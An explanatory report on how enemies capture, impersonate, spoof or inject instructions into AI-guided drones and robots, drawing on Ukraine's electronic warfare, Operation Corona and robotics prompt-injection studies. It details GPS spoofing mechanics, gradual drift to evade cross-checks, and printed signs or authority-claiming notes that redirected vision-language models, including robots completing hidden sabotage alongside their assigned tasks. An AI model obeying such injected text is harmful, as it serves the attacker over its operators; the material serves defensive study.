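# Capture, Impersonation and Manipulation of Individual AI Instances in War

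## What does it mean to capture, impersonate or deceive a single AI instance?

An armed force that uses artificial intelligence (AI) can run many copies of one system at the same time, in drones, ground robots, munitions and the computers that direct them. Each copy, with its own inputs, memory and task, is an *instance*. An enemy who cannot defeat the whole force may still capture one instance, impersonate one, or deceive one with false information or orders, and then use the result against the rest. Armies have long faced the same problems with prisoners, spies and forged dispatches. Unlike soldiers, though, AI instances can be identical, and an enemy who captures one may be able to open it and read what is stored inside.

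### What the copies share and what each one holds alone

A *field unit* is a drone, munition, robot or computer near the enemy that carries an AI instance or takes direction from one. What the enemy gets by seizing a unit depends on how its designers distributed three things.

*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. A small image-recognition program may have a few million weights, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Identical copies have exactly the same weights. *Context* is what one instance currently holds in working memory, such as instructions, observations, messages and plans. A *key* is a secret number that a unit uses to encrypt messages or prove who sent them.

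A simple formula shows how the first two combine. If *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context of one particular instance, its response is

*response = f(w, c)*

where *f* is the calculation that the software carries out. (Some systems add a random number, which copies can also share.) Two copies with the same *w* and the same *c* give the same response, apart from small rounding differences between chips. Two copies with the same *w* and different contexts may do opposite things: a scout that has filmed a tank column and a scout that has filmed an empty road will send back different advice.

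All units in the fleet share the same weights, but each has its own context, apart from the standing instructions that the designers write into every unit and whatever the units radio to one another. A force can load the same key into every unit, which is simple to manage, or give each unit its own, which limits what the loss of one unit exposes.

### Where the model runs

The model can run on a computer inside the unit, so it can act without a radio link. This is the main reason to put it there when the enemy jams radio. But the unit then carries the model's weights, context, keys and software towards the enemy. If a drone comes down without exploding, the enemy gets a complete copy of them all, though they may still have to get past any locks the designers added.

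In a second arrangement, a nearby vehicle, such as a command truck or a larger drone a few kilometres back, holds the model and runs instances for a group of units. The forward units carry cameras, radios and keys, and an enemy who seizes one gets those and perhaps the last few minutes of its data. The vehicle is more valuable to capture because it holds the weights and the contexts of every instance it runs, and those contexts amount to the plans of the whole group. It is also within range of artillery and raiding parties.

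The model can also run in a data centre hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Capturing a unit on the battlefield then does not yield the weights, and an enemy who wants them has to break into the data centre or its network. But the unit depends on a long communications link and goes blind or idle when the link fails. An enemy who holds a working unit and its key can also keep sending the model pictures and observing its answers until the operators notice and cut the unit off. This gives the enemy some access to the model, though much less than *white-box access*, which means holding a model's weights and internal workings.

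The war in Ukraine has moved computing closer to the enemy. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, reports that Ukrainian forces came to depend on the commercial satellite internet service Starlink, with as many as 200,000 terminals by October 2025. They then adapted their software to expect weak or broken connections, mixing satellite links with mobile networks, radio relays and local processing. Russia has meanwhile put cameras and mesh networks into long-range attack drones, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). Each drone in a mesh network relays the others' radio traffic, so a drone that defenders recover was, until shortly before, part of the communications system as well as a weapon.

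### Four attacks on one scout

Four different things can go wrong with a single instance, and each has a rough counterpart among human soldiers.

| Attack | What the enemy does | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing the unit | Takes physical possession of the machine and what it stores | Prisoner |
| Impersonation | Poses as a unit or a commander of the other side | Infiltrator |
| False data | Changes what the unit's sensors pick up | Ruse |
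| Injected instructions | Places text where the model will read it and follow it | Forged order |

An invented example helps distinguish capture, impersonation and deception. A fleet has 1,000 identical scout drones. Each carries its own computer, which runs a model more capable than anything now in service. The model interprets camera images, reads written orders and reports in sentences. Every drone stores the same cryptographic key. Scout 417 has orders to watch a bridge until dawn and report what crosses.

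Suppose the enemy brings 417 down intact with a net and reads its memory. The enemy gets the weights, which are the same in the other 999 scouts, and the context, which contains the order about the bridge and any messages other units sent to 417, perhaps including a meeting point. It doesn't learn what the other scouts have seen but not shared. A human prisoner would also know his own orders and some of what his comrades had said. But the enemy can run the scout's model on its own computers as often as it likes and question a thousand copies in parallel, which no captor can do with a prisoner.

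The enemy can impersonate a drone or its commander without capturing a drone, although having one helps. With the fleet key, it can send a message that appears to come from 417 and reports an empty bridge. It can also pose as the commander and order scout 418 to land in a certain field. Both attacks exploit weak *authentication*, the check that a message or unit is genuine. If the fleet has no such check, the enemy needs only a transmitter on the right frequency.

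In the third attack, the enemy lets 417 keep flying and does not interfere with its radio. It broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, so that the drone computes a position three kilometres from the true one, or it parks inflatable tanks beside the bridge. The drone then sends an authentic, correctly signed report that is wrong, and checking the sender will not reveal the error. Sending a false signal that a receiver takes for a genuine one is *spoofing*, whereas jamming only drowns a signal out. The law of war allows much of this between human armies. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, lists camouflage and decoys as permitted ruses.

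Finally, the enemy paints a sentence on the roadway saying that the survey is over and that all scouts should fly to a point behind enemy lines. A model that reads text in pictures may follow the sentence as if a commander had sent it. This is *prompt injection*, which changes the instance's task, whereas false data changes its record of the world. Prompt injection only loosely resembles forging an order. A forger imitates a letterhead and a signature because a human officer would ignore an order with no visible author. Injected text can work without claiming any authority, because the model receives its orders and its observations through the same context, without a firm boundary between them.

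An enemy would combine capture, impersonation and deception. It could read 417's weights, test painted sentences on its own copy of the model until one works, and then send that sentence to 418 by radio under 417's name.

### Friction

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word *friction* for the accidents, errors and uncertainty that make simple things hard in war. He observed that a battalion looks like one solid piece but consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay or a mistake.

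Some writers on AI risk expect an army of identical copies to avoid much of this. The copies would have no rival careers, private loyalties or fear, and one could predict another by running the same model on the same inputs. In one proposed design, several vehicles each run the same commander instance. The same inputs always produce the same orders, so the enemy gains nothing by destroying one vehicle.

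Others answer that copies can be captured and fooled like anyone else. The design with many identical commanders works only while they all have the same inputs, and an enemy can break that condition by spoofing one vehicle's navigation. The others could outvote the spoofed one, but they would need a way to know that each vote comes from a genuine vehicle and that the enemy is not casting several.

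Much of the disagreement is about where distrust in human armies comes from. If it comes mainly from conflicting interests, identical weights remove a good part of it, at least so far as the weights and not the context determine what an instance pursues. Identical weights do little if distrust comes mainly from uncertainty about who is speaking or whether a report is true, since 417 and its impostor may send exactly the same words. The scout example shows that machines face this uncertainty too. Nobody has been able to measure how much distrust comes from conflicting interests, and so how much copies would remove, because no force has yet fought with general-purpose copies. It is also unclear whether the weakness would favour an AI adversary spread over many machines or the people opposing it.

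### How far autonomy has come in the field

Most of the AI now flying in Ukraine is far simpler than scout 417. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the standard device as a camera and a small computer that technicians mount beside a drone's flight electronics. The pilot flies most of the way and hands over to the computer for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. Some versions only follow a patch of contrast in the image, and others run trained models that tell one type of vehicle from another.

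*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test that NPR reporters watched of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone used by dozens of Ukrainian units. The pilot selected a moving car on his monitor, the system locked on, and he let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind the drone, told NPR that its software is very different from the AI in data centres and called such drones "just sort of calculators". He sells them, so he has reason to make them sound harmless, but his description fits what the reporters saw.

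The Kolibri 10, another Ukrainian drone, follows the same pattern. According to its manufacturer, cited in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the operator confirms the attack and the drone then homes in even if it loses contact.

Coordination between drones is also modest. Ukrainian units that use software from the company Swarmer typically launch three to eight drones together, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, who found frontline soldiers wary of larger groups because of unreliable communications and higher cost. In February 2026 the researchers also judged that AI-equipped ground robots were not yet widely used, because constantly changing terrain makes training a model expensive. That may be changing, since by November the manufacturer TENCORE was moving towards mass production of an autonomy module for ground vehicles,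 as Militarnyi reported in *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026).

Russia went further in the second half of 2026. Dubow (2026) reports in an opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator picked out targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. On 2 December Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) adds in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using widely available single-board computers that cost around $100.

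Kyiv's defenders jam both satellite navigation and radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that when jamming keeps a drone from identifying its target, some versions search for another until they run out of fuel, while others strike without precise identification (Adevărul, *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*). Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, but Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, also says that some drones are fully autonomous and others are partly remote-controlled. He adds that the recognition software produces many false positives (OBOZ.UA, *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*).

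A program that picks its own target is still narrow. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst whom UNN interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that it compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards the best match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, also judges that drone autonomy still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. A general-purpose agent would take orders in ordinary language and plan its own work across many tasks, and no army is publicly known to field one as a soldier.

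The four attacks therefore do not all apply to the machines now in the field. An enemy can shoot down and dismantle a drone that runs a vision program, or show its camera a decoy. If a pilot steers the drone by radio, the enemy can try to take over the link. Painted sentences would achieve nothing, because the program cannot take written instructions. Battlefields can supply evidence about captured hardware and false signals, but evidence about injected orders has to come from the language-model agents that companies and researchers run on ordinary computers.

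## How can an opponent feed a field unit false information?

A field unit gets its information through sensors and radios, and an enemy can send false input to each of them. In Ukraine the main target has been satellite navigation. Most long-range drones there use it, and its signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them.

### How a false signal takes over a receiver

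The satellites of the American GPS, and of similar Russian, European and Chinese systems, continually broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It then computes the point that fits all the distances. Because the clock in a cheap receiver is never exactly right, the receiver treats the clock's error as a fourth unknown, alongside latitude, longitude and height, and so needs at least four satellites. For each satellite,

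*measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)*

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. If an enemy delays one satellite's signal by 100 nanoseconds, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 30 metres. Delaying every signal by 100 nanoseconds would not change the computed position, since the receiver would correct for the shared delay as a clock error. To change a drone's computed position, the attacker has to shift the signals by different amounts. Displacing scout 417 by three kilometres takes shifts of up to about ten microseconds (millionths of a second).

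The attacker also has to make the receiver follow the false signals. The format of civilian satellite signals is public, and according to *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), less than $100 of radio hardware is enough to imitate them. The American engineers Psiaki and Humphreys describe a careful way to take over the receiver. The attacker transmits a copy of each satellite's signal at low power, lined up with the genuine one, and gradually raises the power. The receiver's tracking loops, which follow each signal from moment to moment, eventually lock onto the copies. The attacker then slides the copies away from the genuine signals, and the computed position moves with them. The rule of thumb in GPS World's *Drone Hack* is that the capture is complete once each copy has shifted by two microseconds (600 metres) or is at least ten times as strong as the original.

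A cruder attacker jams the receiver until it loses the satellite signals, then transmits stronger false ones when the receiver starts searching again. Jamming alone leaves the receiver without a position, so the drone's software can detect the problem and switch to another navigation method, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal.

In 2012 Todd Humphreys's team at the University of Texas tested GPS spoofing on a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone, at White Sands in New Mexico. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* reports that the team took over the drone even though it also carried an altimeter, a magnetometer (an electronic compass) and motion sensors. The testers had switched off the drone's mode for flying without GPS because they wanted a target that relied on GPS, according to Unmanned Systems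 Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The test showed that extra sensors do not protect a drone whose software gives GPS priority over them, but it did not show how a drone set up not to rely on GPS would have performed.

### Drones diverted over Ukraine

Ukraine has since used spoofing on a large scale against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. A Shahed's autopilot steers towards stored coordinates, so if its computed position is too far east, it turns west. On the night of 1 December 2024 Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys, of which Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 as "lost", according to Euronews (2024). The lost share had been 22% in October, according to an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare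 to Redirect Shahed Drones*. In a larger attack on 26 November, Ukraine shot down 76 of 188 drones and said spoofing had diverted another 95 (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*).

These numbers come from Ukraine's air force, and "lost" covers every drone that neither reached a target nor was shot down. Some of those will have been jammed or broken down, and some were cheap decoys that Russia never meant to hit anything. The arrivals in Belarus are better evidence of steering, because an independent Belarusian monitoring group, Hajun, counted them. Hajun recorded 151 Shaheds there in November 2024, according to Warrior Maven's *Ukraine Jams, Re-Directs Russian Drone Swarm Attack*. So many end up in Belarus because spoofing turns a drone gradually and cannot send it straight back the way it came.

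Spoofers can also falsify a drone's altitude reading. A drone whose receiver computes too high an altitude descends, and Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Ukrainian spoofing was tricking some Shaheds into landing. Cascade Systems, which makes the Lima spoofing and jamming system, told Ukrainska Pravda that Lima had diverted over 10,000 drones in the first quarter of 2026 (Hubina, *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles*, 2026). Cascade sells the system, and no outside count supports the figure.

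Russia feeds false information to Ukrainian drones. Transmitters in Kaliningrad have sent some of them towards Finland and the Baltic states, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones*.

### Russia's replies

Russia first improved the antennas. A multi-element antenna picks up each radio wave at several points, and its electronics combine the outputs so that waves from a chosen direction cancel. With *n* elements it can blank out *n* − 1 directions. The four-element Kometa-M4 therefore resists three sources of interference and the eight-element Kometa-M8 seven, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Geran carried four elements in mid-2023 and sixteen by March 2025. The arrangement of the elements also matters. An apparent Russian technical report attributed high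 Ukrainian interception rates in 2024 to a design that simply placed two four-element modules side by side.

Ukraine kept pace for some time. In early 2026, well after the Gerans moved to sixteen-element antennas, a Ukrainian air force official still claimed that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of them in some night attacks, about the same share as in late 2024. By October Beskrestnov was reporting antennas with 32 elements, which he estimates double the number of transmitters Ukraine needs around each drone (Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential adviser*). He also thinks Ukraine is at a disadvantage, because adding elements to an antenna is easier than adding transmitter sites.

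TechRadar's *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* reports that the new 32-element antenna combines two 16-element arrays that cover different satellite frequencies. If so, it can blank out no more directions on either frequency than before, but Ukraine has to transmit on both to jam it. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare commander who uses the name Alkhimik and helps develop Lima says that two systems, one for each band, would jam it easily.

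The second reply was to rely less on satellites. Every Shahed has an inertial navigation system, which starts from a known point and works out its position from measured accelerations and turns. Small errors add up. A weapon that relies on inertial navigation alone may drift by about 2,000 metres for every 100 kilometres, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*. That is accurate enough to find a city but not a particular substation. The Geran-4, which Russia began using in autumn 2026, carries an American-made magnetometer that reduces gyroscope drift. It also has an optical system called Susanin, which compares the ground below with stored images (Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*). Jamming and satellite spoofing do not directly affect the optical system.

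### What signed satellite signals do not stop

One defence is for satellites to prove that their signals are genuine. Europe's Galileo system, for instance, adds to its navigation messages a cryptographic tag that an impostor cannot compute in time. Most receivers cannot yet check such tags (*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*, 2025).

A receiver that checks authentication tags can still be fooled by copies of genuine signals. The tag verifies what the satellite transmitted, but the receiver computes its position from when the signals arrive. An attacker can record real signals, tags included, and retransmit them a moment later without breaking any code. In the simplest form, *meaconing*, the attacker rebroadcasts all the signals received by one antenna, and the victim computes that antenna's position instead of its own. The extra delay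 appears as an error in the victim's clock. A receiver with an accurate clock and a rough estimate of its last position may detect the jump, according to *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025).

A more capable attacker delays each satellite's signal separately, which can change the computed position without changing the time. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) describes a way to make a relayed signal seem to arrive early, in which the attacker starts transmitting each piece of data before fully receiving it. Signed signals therefore rule out the simple attack of fabricating a satellite broadcast on a laptop and force the enemy to relay genuine signals in real time.

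### False pictures

A drone that navigates by image matching compares its camera's view with stored pictures and takes the position where they agree best. Defenders can spoil the match with smoke, or by changing the landmarks around a likely target. Cloud, poor light, changes in the landscape and bad reference images also degrade the method, according to Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*. Leading the drone to a chosen wrong place is much harder than confusing it, because the false terrain would have to match the stored pictures better than the real terrain does, frame after frame.

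The reference pictures are easy to get. Beskrestnov says that even Google's satellite images are good enough for basic navigation (UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*). Russian drones also photograph Ukraine almost daily, so the reference pictures would soon show repainted roofs.

Decoys work on people as well as software. Russia launched 196 decoy drones alongside 270 armed ones in a single attack in December 2025, and it has fitted dummy air-to-air missiles to Shaheds to frighten off Ukrainian aircraft and draw interceptors (Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). Decoys lose their value once the enemy learns what it actually hit. In October 2026, Beskrestnov asked Ukrainians not to post videos of strikes because the footage helps Russia check how well its drones recognise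 targets.

Adversarial images exploit the vision model itself. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter its output, then adjust a pattern step by step until the model labels a tank as a bus. The attacker can then print the pattern and stick it on the tank. To a person checking the picture, the pattern may look like a meaningless blotch, but the tank would still be recognizable, though a good inflatable tank might well fool the same person. Without the weights, the attacker has to send the model many test images, or develop the pattern on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

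The danger is greater in *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and written instructions directly into movement. A false image may change what the robot does without producing any intermediate output, such as a list of detected objects, that an operator could inspect. Small errors can also accumulate, since each movement changes what the camera sees next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of robots run by large AI models, covers 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies up to August 2026. Most attacks targeted either perception or the interface through which the model issues actions, while defences were concentrated at the last stage, where software checks an action before or while the robot carries it out.

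Those counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often an attack would succeed in the field. Liu and colleagues point out that a physical pattern has to work across changing distances, angles and light, and when partly hidden. They also argue that a test should trace an attack through to the robot's physical actions. An attack that changes a model's answer to a still photograph may have much less effect on a drone that sees the same object from many angles as it approaches.

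### Control and video links

An opponent can also send a drone false commands. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret said that his unit had posed as the operators of Russian drones. For a time, it sent drones a command to reconnect to their controllers, which made them drop the real connection, fail to make a new one and fall to the ground. Secret also said that such a method can stop working overnight, when Russian engineers change the drone's software or hardware.

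Authenticated commands would stop this kind of impersonation. Video needs encryption, since anyone with a suitable receiver can watch an unprotected feed. Drone pilots on both sides have been moving their video to higher frequencies, including some that Secret's equipment can't pick up, but this hides the feed only until the other side gets better receivers.

The earliest Geran drones had no link to hijack because they flew a stored route and sent nothing back. Since mid-2025 Russia has fitted Gerans with mesh radios that let operators redirect them in flight. The radios also give Ukraine a channel to attack, which it already jams along with satellite navigation. According to Beskrestnov, the drones still getting through are those that guide themselves (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

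### Cross-checks, and how they fail

A unit can catch a false input by comparing it with another source. A GPS receiver automatically adjusts its amplification, so a sudden drop in amplification can reveal a strong false signal. GPS World's *Detecting False Signals* describes a check of this kind, which its developers tried on data from a live spoofing attack. The check is simple enough for most GPS receivers, but jamming causes the same drop, and jamming is almost everywhere near the front.

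Another check compares the satellite position with the inertial one and rejects the satellite position if the two differ too much. An attacker can stay under the limit by shifting the satellite position slowly. Suppose a drone flies at 180 kilometres an hour and its inertial error grows evenly to 2,000 metres over 100 kilometres, which takes about 33 minutes. The error then grows by roughly one metre a second. If the attacker shifts the satellite position sideways at the same rate, the difference stays within the drone's expected inertial error, and after 100 kilometres the drone is two kilometres off course. The attack is harder to detect if the software keeps using the satellite position to correct the inertial one, because the inertial position then drifts along with the false one. More accurate inertial sensors reduce how far an attacker can shift the position undetected.

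Several drones can check one another's positions by radio. If one transmitter captures five drones spread over two kilometres, all five receive the same false signals with the same relative delays and compute the same position, which reveals the attack. An enemy could avoid detection by aiming a separate signal at each drone or by jamming the link between them. It could also forge a neighbour's report if the drones do not authenticate their messages.

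Cross-checks between identical instances are weakest when the false input is a picture. If three observers each mistake a decoy for a tank one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand times. Three scouts that run the same weights and see the same decoy from similar angles will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. A different kind of sensor would help more than another identical instance. For example, an inflatable tank has no warm engine, so a thermal camera might expose it unless the enemy has added a heater.

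Even when a unit detects interference, the enemy can exploit its response. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal. Secret's unit jams one until it turns back, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

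## Can an opponent forge orders that an AI instance will obey?

A forged order changes what a unit tries to do, whereas false signals mislead it about where it is or what is in front of it. Armies forged orders long before machines could receive them. In one well-documented case, Operation Corona, the Royal Air Force (RAF) gave German pilots false instructions by radio.

### Operation Corona

In 1943 German night fighters relied on ground controllers, who told them by radio where to find British bombers. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes how the RAF broke in on the controllers' frequencies. A listening station at Kingsdown in Kent listened for a German controller and noted the frequency. Engineers at the Rugby transmitter then had less than two minutes to tune to it. They transmitted at just enough power for a checking station to confirm the setting, then switched to high power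 once the German speakers at Kingsdown were ready to talk. Many of the speakers were Jews who had fled Germany. According to Secret WW2's *Operation Corona*, they sent the fighters away from the bombers or told them to land at once.

The RAF first used Corona on the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. A British account from 1946, reproduced in TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*, claims that the German night defences were in chaos before the raid ended. It says that a furious German controller warned his crews to "beware of another voice", and that when he swore, the RAF's impostor told the pilots that the Englishman was now swearing.

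The losses that night suggest a smaller effect. The Germans had worked out that Kassel was the target, and Bomber Command lost 43 of the 569 aircraft it sent there, or 7.6%. Nobody knows how many it would have lost without Corona. The RAF valued the method enough to use it on every raid from 3 November.

The Luftwaffe answered by replacing its male controllers with women. It apparently believed that the false voices came from the bombers, and the RAF did not let women fly on operations. The RAF then put German-speaking women on the air at Kingsdown, so a woman's voice no longer identified a genuine controller. By one account, some crews also learned to ignore fog warnings because Corona had sent false ones, and died when the fog was real.

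### One stream of text

A night-fighter pilot heard his orders through headphones and saw the sky through a windscreen. A language model has no such separation. Software first cuts written instructions into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A model that also handles images has a second component that turns the camera picture into lists of numbers of the same kind. In simplified form,

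*output = L(T(instructions), V(image))*

where *T* converts the text, *V* converts the image and *L* is the language model that works on both together. By the time *L* computes its output, a commander's order and a sentence painted on a road are parts of the same sequence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, call this a "unified natural-language context channel" and trace injection attacks back to it.

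Developers put markers between an operator's instructions and the data that a model reads, and they train models not to follow instructions in the data. However, the model processes the markers as input, like the rest of the text, so training reduces the chance that it will follow such instructions but does not eliminate it.

An enemy can give an AI instance false orders in two ways. The first is to send a forged order through the channel that carries real ones, which requires breaking into the radio link or the computer that assigns tasks, or holding a valid key. Corona was an attack of this kind, and better authentication would have stopped it. The second is to put text in the scene, where the model reads it through the camera, so the enemy doesn't need access to the radio link. Checking the sender of the order doesn't detect this, because the genuine order is still in the context, correctly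 signed, beside the enemy's sentence.

An enemy can also write a sign that claims to come from the unit's commander. An AI instance should give that claim no weight, since anyone can paint such a sign, but experiments show that instances often give it some.

### Signs that redirected drones and vehicles

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable signs could take over vehicles and drones directed by models that interpret images. Their attacker knew the task and the model's standing instructions and could send the model test images, but had no access to its weights. A language model proposed phrases. A search program then tried them in different colours, kept the combinations that worked best and generated similar ones. The program scored each sign on many pictures of the scene, because an attacker rarely knows exactly what the camera will see.

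For a physical test, the researchers parked a second robotic vehicle in front of the first, so that the right command was to stop, and placed a printed sign on or near the obstacle. They photographed the scene from the first vehicle's camera in varying light. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the command to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it was to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, an openly available model, chose the wrong command in 54% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with it to one side, compared with 17% without a sign.

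In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other, and then it landed in the debris in 92% of runs. Burbano and colleagues give their highest success rate as 95.5% in their introduction but 93% in their conclusion. On the pictures they used to search for effective signs, the signs worked best when the task was to track objects from the air, succeeding in about 92% of cases with either GPT or InternVL. On new pictures, the signs succeeded in 71% to 91% of cases with GPT, depending on the task, and in 51% to 67% with InternVL. Without a sign, InternVL made the attacker's preferred choice in 15% to 33% of cases, so the signs affected it less than those rates suggest.

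The choice of words mattered most. In the landing task with GPT, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain black and white 25.5%, and a good phrase in good colours 73%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so an attacker can use a language that bystanders do not read. In the tracking task, a written label on a civilian car led the system to mistake it for the police car it was looking for. The label gave the system false information rather than an instruction, as an inflatable tank does, but required only a few words.

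### Notes on a robot's worktable

While Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that work, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of message in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a real robot's worktable, with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan how to put a fruit in the correct basket. A printed note lay below the baskets. They tested 20 attacking notes and one harmless note with three table arrangements, three phrasings of the operator's order and three models, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 5,670 trials.

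The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never changed the result. These averages hide large differences between notes:

- Notes worded like ordinary workplace labels never worked on any model.
- Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the order, and in 6% to 13% with Qwen.
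- Notes that simply contradicted the order, without claiming any authority, worked in 20% to 47% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini.

An enemy would pick its notes deliberately, so the average success rate understates the danger. The most effective note succeeded in 80% of trials across all three models. More detailed orders from the operator did not help. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule never succeeded when the operator just named the basket, but they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o when the operator spelled out the whole rule.

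Each model had to explain its plan briefly, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them. The explanations don't fully support that conclusion, because a model writes its explanation as part of the same answer as the plan, and the explanation may not describe how the model reached the plan. They do rule out the possibility that the notes worked as unreadable noise, like an adversarial pattern.

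All three models are well behind the current frontier, and the study tested only their plans, without a robot arm carrying them out. A moving scout would see a sign from changing distances and might misread it, though it would also have more chances to read it.

### When one model directs several robots

Several units may depend on one command vehicle that plans for the whole group. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a small version of this arrangement in a simulated kitchen, where one language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned for up to three robots. They ran 252 simulations and inserted hostile text into either the task order or a robot's list of observations. Because the text went straight into the model's input, with no camera that might misread it, the researchers treat the attacks' success rates as upper bounds.

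The experiment compared forged orders with text that the model merely reads. Each attack's score was the share of the attacker's steps that the robots completed. A blunt instruction with no justification scored 50% when it appeared in the task order and 20% when it appeared as an observation, so the source of the text had some effect on the model. When the instruction posed as an official override or a hazard notice, the gap shrank to ten percentage points or less.

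The route mattered again for longer sabotage. Two-action attacks scored about the same by either route, 63% as observations and 57% as orders. Attacks that required four actions in the right sequence scored 15% as observations and 45% as orders. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the planner builds a forged order into its list of subtasks, which keeps the sabotage going from step to step. If that holds for larger systems, painted text might be enough to make a drone land, but a long deception would need access to the command channel.

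Hostile text also affected robots that had not observed it. When the researchers put it in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out sabotage in all five runs, although neither robot had sent the other a forged message. The same model call handled both robots, so the text was in the model's input when it chose the second robot's action. Text in the second robot's observations never affected the first robot. The researchers suggest that the model had written the first robot's action before it reached the hostile text. That cannot be right for a model that reads its whole input before writing, and the cause remains unclear.

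Giving each robot its own model call stopped the spread in all five runs, but the robot that had observed the text still followed it. Text tailored to the second robot's task then spread through the group's shared memory in one run out of five. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, and zero cases in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. When the researchers repeated the original shared-call test, the second robot carried out sabotage in three runs out of five.

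In 43% of the attacks on teams, the robots completed both the sabotage and their assigned task, so a commander who checked only whether the task was done would have missed the sabotage.

### Telling the model what to ignore

The easiest defence is to rank the sources of instruction and tell the model to follow only the top ones. Samarakoon and colleagues tried this by warning the model to disregard any text in the scene. They also tried a second call to the same model, which checked the plan against the operator's order, and a program that found text in the image and painted over it. The table gives the share of trials in which the notes still succeeded.

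| Model | No defence | Warning | Second check | Text painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when the operator's warning stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time. A ranking of sources helps only if the model keeps track of where each sentence came from. The notes containing claims of authority succeeded because the models often relied on those claims.

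Painting over the text worked every time, but it also stops a scout from reading the road signs, number plates and unit markings it is there to report. The researchers did not test notes written to get past these defences, and an enemy who knew of the second check would try to write a note that fooled the checker as well.

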